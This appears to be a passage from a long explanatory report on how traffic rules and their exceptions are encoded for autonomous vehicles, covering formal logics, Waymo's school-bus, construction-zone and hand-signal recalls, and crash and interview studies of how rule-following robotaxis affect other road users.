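The judge's instructions also tell it to accept reasonable approximations when the available terms can't express a rule exactly, and to prefer a rough but correct program to another round of revision. This suits a system that predicts where other road users will go, but software that checks whether a car has obeyed the law would need a stricter judge. Applying the rules in every scene made the predictions worse, so the researchers trained a separate network to decide when to use them.

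Mathematical checks can be stricter. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) translate Chinese traffic rules into temporal logic and verify them by combining two established techniques, equivalence verification and model checking. Equivalence verification tests whether two formal descriptions always give the same result. Model checking searches the states a system can reach for any that break a requirement. An equivalence test could have found the difference between the two Nevada turn-signal rules, because the car that signals for a mile satisfies only one of them, but it couldn't have established which rule the legislature intended. Wan and colleagues note that traffic rules in ordinary language often contain hidden assumptions.

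### Writing the assumptions down

In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), Salem, Nolte and colleagues want developers to record those assumptions. They criticise direct translation into logic, including the Munich group's work, because the finished formulas don't show the choices that went into them. Their alternative uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. It links each required manoeuvre to the facts that lead to it, the assumptions behind those facts and the legal source. A program called a reasoner then works out which manoeuvres the rules allow in a given scene.

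Their example is the German law on pedestrian crossings, which requires drivers to let people cross if they foreseeably intend to use the crossing. The software can't observe an intention directly, so the researchers assumed that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it, and had the car stop in that case.

In one test of the rule, the pedestrian stands beside the crossing, and the reasoner concludes that the car must stop. In a second test, she starts to cross a little before the crossing, on the side nearer the car. The written legal analysis treats her as near the crossing in both scenes, but "near" has a narrower meaning in the code, which divides the road into zones and counts only the zone beside the crossing as near. In the second scene the reasoner therefore concludes that the car should keep its speed, and the car hits her.

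Because the assumption was written down, the researchers could find it and change it. They removed the requirement that the pedestrian be in a particular place. They consider this legally sensible because German courts have sometimes allowed people to cross beside the markings. But the car now stops for anyone standing on the sidewalk near a crossing, including people waiting for a friend. This is safer for the pedestrian in the second scene, but it will probably puzzle the driver behind the car.

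The original rules had passed the reasoner's consistency check, but Salem and colleagues stress that a consistent specification can still be wrong and that experts have to validate it. Recording assumptions lets reviewers see where someone had to make a choice, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity. It also takes a lot of effort. This example covers only one pedestrian, one crossing and two scenes, and a developer would need to do the same for a whole traffic code. Even then, the record won't include assumptions that people made without noticing.

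### Expert review and redrafting

Expert review can partly solve both problems. A lawyer who reads a formula beside the statute can spot a missing exception, and may know a court decision that settles a vague phrase. Court decisions can provide a lot of detail, as the twenty rules about one painted line show, but they cover only disputes that reached a court. Where there is no decision, the lawyer can offer only an opinion, and another lawyer may disagree. Salem and colleagues report a more basic objection in Germany, where legal scholars don't generally accept that anyone may formalise the law.

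Companies and public authorities can disagree in the same way. In 2021, San Francisco and the robotaxi company Cruise disputed whether Cruise's cars could legally stop in certain places to pick up and drop off passengers. Further checks on Cruise's code wouldn't have settled the dispute, because it was about what the law allowed.

Lawmakers can address ambiguity directly by redrafting the law. One extra sentence in the Nevada code could settle whether the signal for entering a centre turn lane also counts towards the left turn, which would also help human drivers. Singapore has gone further with a technical reference for autonomous vehicles, first published in 2019. It identifies traffic rules that don't carry over to software, such as the duty to check the rear-view mirror before changing lanes, and restates others more formally.

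Doing this for a whole traffic code would be much harder. In 2019 the British developer Five AI proposed a "digital highway code" for autonomous vehicles. The law commissions that advise on reform in Britain replied that such a code might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce". A legislature could replace "reasonable safety" with a gap in seconds, but it would need different figures for rain, darkness, heavy trucks and perhaps each type of vehicle. The rule would also lose the flexibility that made the loose wording useful.

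## Whether exceptions and human instructions can be encoded

Even a precisely worded traffic code would contain rules that suspend other rules. A driver may have to cross the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance through, or stop at a green light because a police officer is holding up a hand. Legislators can write some of these exceptions into the statute, but others begin only when someone on the road waves, puts out cones or blocks the lanes with a patrol car.

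Manas and Paschke distinguish exceptions from violations in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*. An exception occurs when a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, while a violation occurs when the car breaks a rule that does apply. A compliance monitor that can't tell them apart will report a violation when a car makes way for an ambulance.

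### Writing the exception into the formula

One technique is to put the exception inside the temporal-logic formula. Manas and Paschke start from the German rule on red lights, which looks like this with shortened names:

G( at-intersection ∧ red-light → stopped-before-line )

As before, G means "always" and ∧ means "and". "Stopped" means moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second, and the line must be no more than a metre ahead. They then add an exception for emergency vehicles, using ∨ for "or":

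G( at-intersection ∧ red-light → stopped-before-line ∨ (emergency-vehicle-behind ∧ across-line) )

A car that crosses the line on red now satisfies the formula if an emergency vehicle is behind it. For brevity, the example omits a test for whether the emergency vehicle's blue light or siren is on.

The exception was tested on simulated scenes. In one, the car makes way for an emergency vehicle. In an altered version, the car stays behind the line and the emergency vehicle runs into it. This was counted as a violation because the car should have given way, but the stationary car satisfies the printed formula, since "stopped before the line" is still one of the two permitted options. The formula permits the car to cross but doesn't encode the legal duty to make way, which would need a separate formula.

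The exception can also end too soon. Suppose the car crosses the line to make way for an ambulance, and the light is still red after the ambulance squeezes past. The emergency vehicle is no longer behind the car, and the car is no longer before the line. If the software still counts the car as being at the intersection, it is now in violation. This didn't happen in the researchers' scene because the light had turned green by then. An "until" operator would fix the problem by letting the car stay past the line until it has cleared the intersection.

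Manas and Paschke assume that the software detects exceptions correctly, but acknowledge that it may not always do so. Their monitor also took about 2.7 seconds to evaluate each rule, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels nearly 38 metres in that time. They suggest checking for exceptions only when something like an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian is present. This would save computing time, but the software would first have to detect the vehicle or pedestrian.

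Nested formulas also get long. An officer's signal can override red lights, stop signs, solid lines and one-way streets, so an engineer has to add the same exception to each of those formulas. If an ambulance can override the officer, every formula needs another layer.

### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible logic keeps the exception outside the rule. The engineer writes each rule as something that normally holds, and a separate list states which rule defeats which. Suppose a car has three rules:

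- R1: if the light is red, stop.
- R2: if an officer waves the car on, go.
- R3: if a person is in the car's path, stop.

According to the list, R2 defeats R1 and R3 defeats R2. To decide whether the car should go, the software looks for a rule in favour of going whose condition is met. It then collects every rule against going whose condition is also met. The car should go only if each of those opposing rules is defeated by a rule in favour.

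When an officer waves the car through a red light, R2 defeats R1 and the car goes. If a pedestrian then steps out, R3 also applies, nothing defeats it, and the car stops. When she reaches the sidewalk, the car may go again. Defeasible logic lets a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, which ordinary logic does not allow. This suits traffic, where new facts often change what a driver should do.

Under a rulebook's priority ordering, a car that passes a red light on an officer's signal still gets a violation score for the red-light rule. In defeasible logic, the signal defeats that rule, so the car has no duty to stop and violates nothing. A "deontic" version of the logic adds terms for what a driver must, must not and may do, so it could distinguish permission to cross the line from a duty to make way. Manas and Paschke cite work by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues that used deontic defeasible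 logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, but object that it covers only written rules and leaves out the local customs that drivers learn from experience.

In defeasible logic, an engineer can write one rule for obeying a traffic officer and rank it above the rules it overrides, without rewriting them. But someone has to anticipate every pair of rules that might conflict. If no one has ranked the officer's signal against a lowered barrier at a railway crossing, the logic doesn't determine which to follow, and the car needs a default. Basic defeasible logic also has no operators for time, so an engineer who needs "until" has to add it.

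### A school-bus rule with the wrong priority

Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, and its recall filings are good public evidence of how exceptions to traffic rules fail. Waymo doesn't publish how its software encodes those rules. It may use formulas, ranked rules, a learned model or a mixture, so a rule written out to explain one of its failures is only an illustration.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a bus that was letting students off. In its opening summary, the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and said similar incidents had probably already happened.

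Waymo explained one cause of the defect in its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features meant to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Sometimes, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

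In defeasible logic terms, "don't block a priority vehicle" defeated "stay stopped for a school bus". Each rule makes sense on its own, since a car blocking a city bus should usually move and cars around a school bus with its arm out must stay where they are.

The features had been in the software for some time before this behaviour appeared with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software more often classified the car as being in a bus's way. The priority may therefore have been wrong all along, but was exposed only when engineers changed a different part of the system. Testing each rule separately wouldn't have caught this, nor would testing the two together with the old predictions.

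Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. It recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. The corrected software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

### After the fix

The violations continued. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, a video from December 19, 2025, shows a Waymo car slowing but not fully stopping for a school bus while an adult and a child cross in front of it. By then, school-bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had recorded Waymo cars passing buses at least 22 times that school year, with children visible in seven of those cases.

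Waymo told the newspaper that its performance had improved materially since the update. It was also working with the school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The data collection suggests that recognising an active bus was part of the problem. If so, ranking the rules better wouldn't be enough to solve it.

A case on January 12, 2026, had a different cause, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

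The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, whose staff answer a vehicle's questions but don't steer it, to check whether this was "a school bus with active signals". Another human driver went past while it waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

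The car behaved correctly until a human agent gave it a false answer. It had already stopped, so its software presumably had some evidence that the bus was active, but the agent's answer outweighed that evidence. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA announced a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall has worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is separately investigating another passing,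 which happened in Austin on March 25.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if someone detects them. In January, the company's chief safety officer said its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). If that means at least 2,000 a week, the recorded violations are a tiny share of these encounters. But the statement doesn't specify how many of the buses had their stop arms out, and the cars needed an exception only for those.

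Waymo also points out that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Human drivers break the school-bus rule too, and five of them passed the same bus on January 12. Waymo's low injury rate is relevant, but it can't show that the software applies the rule correctly, because most illegal passes, by people or software, don't hit anyone.

### Closed lanes that the cars entered

Cones are another kind of instruction that overrides the normal rules. A row of them can close a freeway lane for a night, even though the painted lines still mark it as open. The software has to treat the row as a boundary, because if it treats each cone only as an object to avoid, the gap between two cones counts as a place to drive.

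According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs in April 2026 without recognising them and entered planned construction zones. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed the May events on software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

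The Phoenix cars therefore failed to detect the closure. In the Bay Area, the "and/or" leaves open whether a particular car missed the construction zone, or recognised it but gave more weight to avoiding other hazards, which the filing doesn't name. The difference matters to an engineer because reordering the rules won't help a car that didn't detect the cones.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger, Elliot Slade, told a local station that his Waymo sped up as it reached construction signs and merging lanes, and that police chased it. He said he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

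Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The July update to the recall filing, published by NHTSA, lists software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips across the country, and on November 19 it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it was still working on a software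 fix.

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes another, stranger incident that preceded the ban. A Waymo car tried to get around a California Highway Patrol "traffic break", in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

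Police signal a traffic break only by how the patrol car moves, without signs or cones. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. An engineer could easily write a rule against passing a weaving patrol car, but someone would have to think of it first. Hogan didn't need the rule because he could guess what the officer wanted.

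### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's second recall, filed on November 19 after a crash on May 8, 2026, concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The fullest account is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also says the car followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer.

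So the car detected the signal, understood it and obeyed it, but didn't retain it. Two invented formulas show how small the mistake can be. The first is "stop while a stop signal is visible":

G( stop-signal-visible → stopped )

The other is "stay stopped until released":

G( stop-signal-visible → (stopped U released) )

Here U means "until". In the following example, the car is already stationary when the officer signals.

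| Time (s) | What the car can see | "Stop while a stop signal is visible" | "Stay stopped until released" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officer signals stop | stay | stay |
| 4 | A passing truck hides the officer | free to go | stay |
| 6 | Officer still hidden, intersection looks clear | free to go | stay |
| 9 | Officer waves the car on | free to go | free to go |

A test in which the officer stays in view can't distinguish the two formulas. To follow the "until" version, the planner needs what engineers call persistent state. It has to store one extra fact, that it is under an instruction to wait, and keep it after the officer is out of view.

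"Released" is hard to define. An officer who has finished may walk away without waving the car on, and a car that waits for a wave would then sit there indefinitely. Releasing the car after a fixed time is risky, because a long line of trucks could outlast any reasonable limit. It might be better to release the car when it has a clear view of where the officer stood, nobody is directing traffic there and the traffic lights are working. That requires the software to tell whether the officer has left or is just hidden from view.

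A car that remembers instructions can also keep acting on a mistaken one. If the software mistakes a pedestrian waving to a friend for an officer, a car using the "visible" formula will move again as soon as the arm goes down. Under the "until" formula, it will keep waiting to be released, and nobody nearby will know that it needs a signal.

Hogan asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. It seems reasonable for the car to require less proof for a stop signal than for a go signal, since an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than an unnecessary start, but a prankster could then hold up a robotaxi by raising a hand.

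Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on November 6.

### Fallbacks need exceptions too

When software can't determine which rule applies, it can fall back on a cautious default, such as pulling over or stopping, but these defaults also need exceptions.

The worst known example involved Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over out of traffic, as its software normally did after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall notice that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

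Pulling over after a crash is a good rule, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The missing exception was that a car must stay still if somebody might be underneath it. The exception would have been easy to add, but it would have had no effect unless the software also recognised that a person might be there.

Staying put can cause trouble on a larger scale. In California, drivers must treat an intersection as an all-way stop when a power cut turns off its traffic light. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo cars stalled at dark signals and blocked streets during an outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also reports that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes and that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. These figures need better confirmation because the article misdescribes the question that the remote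 agent in Austin answered.

### Matching remedies to failures

No single remedy covers all these cases.

| What failed | Clearest case | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software didn't detect the condition | Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Closure data sent to the car, or keeping cars off freeways | Closures nobody announced |
| A less important rule won | School buses, autumn 2025 | A corrected priority | Pairs of rules nobody has compared |
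| The car didn't retain an instruction | Officer's stop signal, May 2026 | Persistent state | Deciding when the instruction ends |
| A person confirmed something false | School bus in Austin, January 2026 | A second check before the car moves | Delay, and errors both checkers share |

Better logic directly addresses the wrong priority and the forgotten instruction. In the other two cases, the car would break the law even with a perfect formula, because the formula was applied to incorrect facts.

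Machine-readable notices of road closures would give the car some of those facts. The Phoenix construction zones were planned, so somebody knew about them in advance. If road authorities published each closure with its lanes and times in a standard format, a car could avoid the ramp without reading the sign. In its July filing, Waymo mentions operational changes to identify planned construction zones more reliably, but doesn't say where the information comes from.

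Published closures will sometimes be wrong, since a crew may start early or leave the cones out late. The safest rule is to treat a lane as closed if either the published data or the cones indicate that it is, although the car will then sometimes avoid an open lane. This rule doesn't help with a traffic break, which an officer may begin without notice.

A company can avoid encoding the exception by restricting where its cars drive. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, however badly its software handles cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November 2026. This remedy is crude but dependable, and it gives engineers time to look for the cause.

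Waymo was less willing to restrict its cars around school buses. Citing 19 incidents, Austin's school district asked it to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The illegal pass on January 12 happened just before eight on a Monday morning, so the restriction would almost certainly have prevented it.

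Waymo could fairly argue that a pause might not have reduced overall risk, because human drivers would have replaced its cars for those hours and they pass school buses too. But Waymo accepted a similar tradeoff on freeways, and the case for a pause is stronger when every car in the fleet may have a known defect. Investigations are also slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months and asks what could improve safety in the meantime.

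A restriction can also conflict with a human instruction. Hogan wonders what a robotaxi should do if police direct it along a detour onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Someone has to decide whether the officer's instruction or the company's restriction takes priority.

Remote assistance lets a person apply the judgment that the exceptions were written for. An agent who has never seen a traffic break can probably still work out what the patrol car is doing. After the spring construction incidents, Waymo made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a freeway construction zone. But agents also make mistakes. If they answered 10,000 questions a week and got one in a thousand wrong (invented figures), cars would act on ten wrong answers a week. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use these agents.

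In Austin, a one-word answer from one remote agent was enough to cancel the stop. To reduce the harm from a wrong answer, the software could refuse to move while its own cameras still show a stop arm, or ask a second agent before it passes anything that might be a school bus. The first safeguard would leave a car stuck whenever it wrongly detected a stop arm, which is one of the situations remote assistance is supposed to resolve. A second agent would help less if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

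Remote assistance works best when few cars need it at once. A single car at an unusual intersection can wait a few seconds for an answer. If a power cut disables traffic signals across a city, hundreds of cars may need help at the same time, and each one that waits in the road adds to the congestion around the others.

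## Whether rule-following cars surprise other road users

A car that stops in the road to wait for a remote agent will confuse the people behind it. It is less clear whether a car confuses anyone when its software works as intended and it obeys the law.

Some people expect a car that always signals, always stops at the line and never speeds to be easier to predict. Others think exact compliance makes the car an outlier among drivers who treat traffic rules loosely. Karl Iagnemma, who ran nuTonomy, the company behind rulebooks, warned in Transport Topics' *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* (about 2017) that a car that drives very differently from everyone else will cause frustration at best and crashes at worst.

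California's records at the time gave him some support. In 13 of 31 collisions involving self-driving cars since the start of 2016, another road user ran into the back of a car in autonomous mode. Two of these happened less than a month apart at the same intersection in Mountain View. Both times, a Waymo prototype stopped to yield before turning right.

### Looking for surprise in crash records

Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison examined a much larger set of crashes in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (2026). They compared 555 crashes involving Waymo and Cruise cars in autonomous mode with 39,270 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The autonomous-mode crashes cover 2014 to 2023 and come from reports that companies must file with California and NHTSA. The human-driven crashes come from a national sample of crash records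 for 2016 to 2021, and include only urban crashes in 13 western states.

The researchers turned each crash into a sequence of events. If an autonomous vehicle starts a right turn, stops to yield and gets hit by the car behind, the sequence is "turn right, stop, yield, contact". Software then measured the difference between any two sequences by adding up the changes needed to turn one into the other, counting 1 for each event added or removed and 2 for each event replaced. A crash recorded as "stop, contact" differs from the example by 2, because "turn right" and "yield" have to be removed. The software grouped similar sequences into 13 clusters for the autonomous vehicles and 16 for the human-driven ones, and the researchers sorted the clusters into 12 situations, such as right turns and lane changes.

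| | Autonomous vehicles | Human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at intersections | 68.5% | 34.9% |
| Crashes in which a vehicle had been standing still | 26.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common type in right turns | rear-end (88.9%) | angle (60.7%) |
| Most common type in left turns | rear-end (83.3%) | angle (68.9%) |
| Crashes with injuries | 11.6% or 14.5% | 36.0% |
| Fatal crashes | none | 0.6% |

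(In an angle crash, the vehicles meet while travelling in different directions. Andriola and colleagues give two different figures for the autonomous vehicles' injury share without explaining why.)

Just over half of the autonomous-vehicle crashes were rear-end collisions. When one vehicle was stopped, it was nearly always the autonomous one.

None of this measures what anyone expected. To find "expectancy violations", Andriola and colleagues read the companies' written accounts of the crashes and identified two kinds. Autonomous vehicles violated other people's expectations by hesitating during turns and by not yielding to emergency vehicles. Human drivers ran red lights and stop signs, which the cars were not prepared for. These violations were found in two situations, turns (76 crashes) and vehicles crossing paths (36 crashes), but the researchers don't report how many of those crashes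 involved a violation.

Their two examples from turns show how much this depends on judgment. In one, a Waymo car started moving when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and the car behind hit it at about 5 miles per hour. The driver behind had good reason to think the Waymo car would keep going. In the other, somebody ran into a Waymo car at about 3 miles per hour while it waited for cross traffic before turning right on a red light. Any lawful driver would have waited there, so it is hard to see whose expectation the car violated.

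### Why the shares are hard to interpret

In California, a company has to report any collision that damages property or injures someone, however slight. The national sample draws on police records, and human drivers often don't call the police after a bump at 3 miles per hour. Leaving out these minor crashes makes human crashes look more severe on average. Suppose the records contain 100 human crashes, 36 of which caused injuries, and another 200 harmless bumps (an invented figure) went unreported. The true injury share would then be 12%, about the same as for the autonomous vehicles.

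The cars also drove on different roads. Waymo and Cruise worked mostly in dense cities with an intersection at every block, while the comparison group includes urban areas from Alaska to New Mexico. A car that crosses more intersections will have a larger share of its crashes there, even if it handles them well. Andriola and colleagues accept that exposure to intersections probably differed, but they still conclude that intersections are much more challenging for autonomous vehicles. The data aren't enough to establish this.

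Rear-end collisions can make up a large share of an autonomous vehicle's crashes because it drives safely enough to avoid most other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them someone hits the driver from behind. An autonomous vehicle that is hit from behind just as often, but avoids four-fifths of the other 70 crashes, has 44 crashes over the same distance. Rear-end collisions then make up 68% of its crashes instead of 30%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, relies on the same arithmetic, in which a crash type that falls faster than the total becomes a smaller share of it.

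A rear-end crash doesn't show that the autonomous vehicle surprised the driver behind it, who may have been looking at a phone. In one situation the Wisconsin team described, both vehicles had stopped, often at a red light, and the rear one then rolled forward into the stationary autonomous vehicle. Researchers in another American crash study suggested that human drivers crash into these cars because they are unsure what to expect. In *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV accepts this as possible but thinks the causes are probably more complex.

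One result does fit the idea that legal stops surprise other drivers. Among autonomous vehicles hit from behind while slowing down, a quarter were at intersections with stop signs, compared with 0.3% in similar crashes of human-driven cars. Some of the autonomous vehicles in this group had stopped for a passenger, and the two sets of crashes still differ in how they were reported and on which roads they happened. But we would expect a gap this large if drivers behind were counting on the car to roll through the stop sign.

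### Crash and injury rates

Crash rates per mile avoid the problem with shares, and the published rates are much lower for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Most come from Waymo. In a peer-reviewed 2024 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Their 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which counts against the view that these cars do badly there.

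Insurance claims are consistent with this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes work by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with recent human-driven models. Claims are useful evidence because other people file them, so they depend less on what the company decides to report.

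The main independent comparison is by Abdel-Aty and Ding of the University of Central Florida. In 2024 they matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most of the matched scenarios. Their data include both driverless cars and cars that need a supervising driver, so the result is less informative about robotaxis than Waymo's own figures.

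Waymo has a stake in these results, and human benchmarks need corrections for problems such as unreported crashes, but only a very large error could reverse an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction is strong evidence against the most worrying version of the outlier claim, in which a law-abiding car confuses people so badly that it is more dangerous than a human driver. It is much weaker evidence about whether the cars surprise people, because most surprises end in hard braking or honking and never reach a crash database. We also can't tell from the crash rates how much following the rules contributes, because the cars, unlike some human drivers, don't drink or text.

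### Stopping, yielding and creeping

Researchers have observed cautious cars confusing people. Some of this work began at the carmaker Nissan, where Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016), in *Developing Social Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, described a socially acceptable car as one that neither impedes the normal flow of traffic nor attracts undue notice, a standard a car can fail even if it obeys every rule.

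Vinkhuyzen, Barry Brown and Mathias Broth later studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a typical scene. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family takes this as an offer and starts to cross. Then the car moves, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The passenger rolls down the window and apologises for the car.

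The car's caution created the danger here. If it had kept going when the adults waved, or waited until they had crossed, nobody would have needed to jump. Either choice was reasonable, but the car switched from one to the other just as the family responded to the first.

Four-way stops produce a similar problem between cars. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars that stop, take a long time to decide, and then set off at the same moment as somebody else and have to stop again. Human drivers settle the order in about a second by reading small movements. The formal stop-sign rule from the Munich group requires a car to stand still for 3 seconds. To a driver waiting on another side of the intersection, a car that does this seems to have given up its turn, so the driver is surprised when it moves, even though it has followed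 the rule exactly.

Brown explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that drivers communicate through gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Brown and colleagues have studied videos of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to work out what these movements mean. A driver who lets a gap grow is offering it to someone, and one who creeps forward is claiming the next turn. If an autonomous car's planner treats a gap only as a safety margin, other drivers will keep mistaking the car's gaps for offers.

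Brown found that the cars' most common response to anything unusual was to stop, sometimes because of a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a junction. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding them, argues that interaction with people has no "time-out mode", although engineers tend to regard stopping as the neutral choice. When a bus stops because its software can't determine what to do, the people around it still have to respond.

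These studies explain how confusion arises but can't show how often it does. Enthusiasts chose which videos to upload, so uneventful drives are probably underrepresented. Much of the footage also shows software that is now several years old.

### What people who live with the cars report

*It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts from 52 people in American cities who had encountered driverless cars while walking, cycling or driving. It counts how many participants raised each theme.

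| Theme | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| The cars drive cautiously and follow the rules | 32 |
| A car got stuck or blocked traffic | 27 |
| The cars drive much like people | 23 |
| The cars behave the same way in similar conditions | 20 |
| It is unclear what a car will do next | 18 |
| The cars cause frustration or anger | 17 |
| The cars drive unlike people | 11 |
| The cars are predictable | 10 |
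| The cars reduce frustration or anger | 10 |

A participant could raise several of these themes, including ones that seem to conflict, and not mentioning a theme doesn't mean that the participant disagreed with it. The sample isn't representative, since nine participants came from an online forum about self-driving cars or were acquaintances of its members. Some of the stories concern Teslas or test cars with a person at the wheel.

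The interviews suggest that "predictable" covers two different things. Several people were sure that a car would stop if they walked in front of it, because it always had. Others complained that the cars slow down or stop in places where a human driver wouldn't. Both groups can be right about the same fleet, since someone can know that a car will yield to them without knowing why it has stopped in the middle of the block.

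A few participants found driverless cars calming because there was nobody inside to be angry with. One cyclist had stopped making rude gestures at drivers.

### Putting a number on surprise

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), researchers at Waymo, including Johan Engström, tested ways to calculate how surprising a movement is. All of them start from a model that gives a probability to each thing a vehicle might do next. The simplest measure is surprisal:

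surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. If a driver is 95% sure that the car ahead will go when the light turns green, its going carries 0.07 bits and its staying put carries 4.3.

This formula helps to reconcile the two claims about compliance. Suppose 80% of human drivers roll through a certain stop sign and 20% stop fully. A driver who expects exactly this mixture from every car gets an average of 0.72 bits of surprise from human traffic. An autonomous vehicle that always stops gives the same driver 2.3 bits every time, so it is an outlier. But a driver who has followed these cars for a year may be 99% sure that they will stop, and then each stop carries only 0.01 bits. The compliant car is now far easier to predict than the human ones, whose behaviour still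 varies however well one knows them. (The percentages are invented.)

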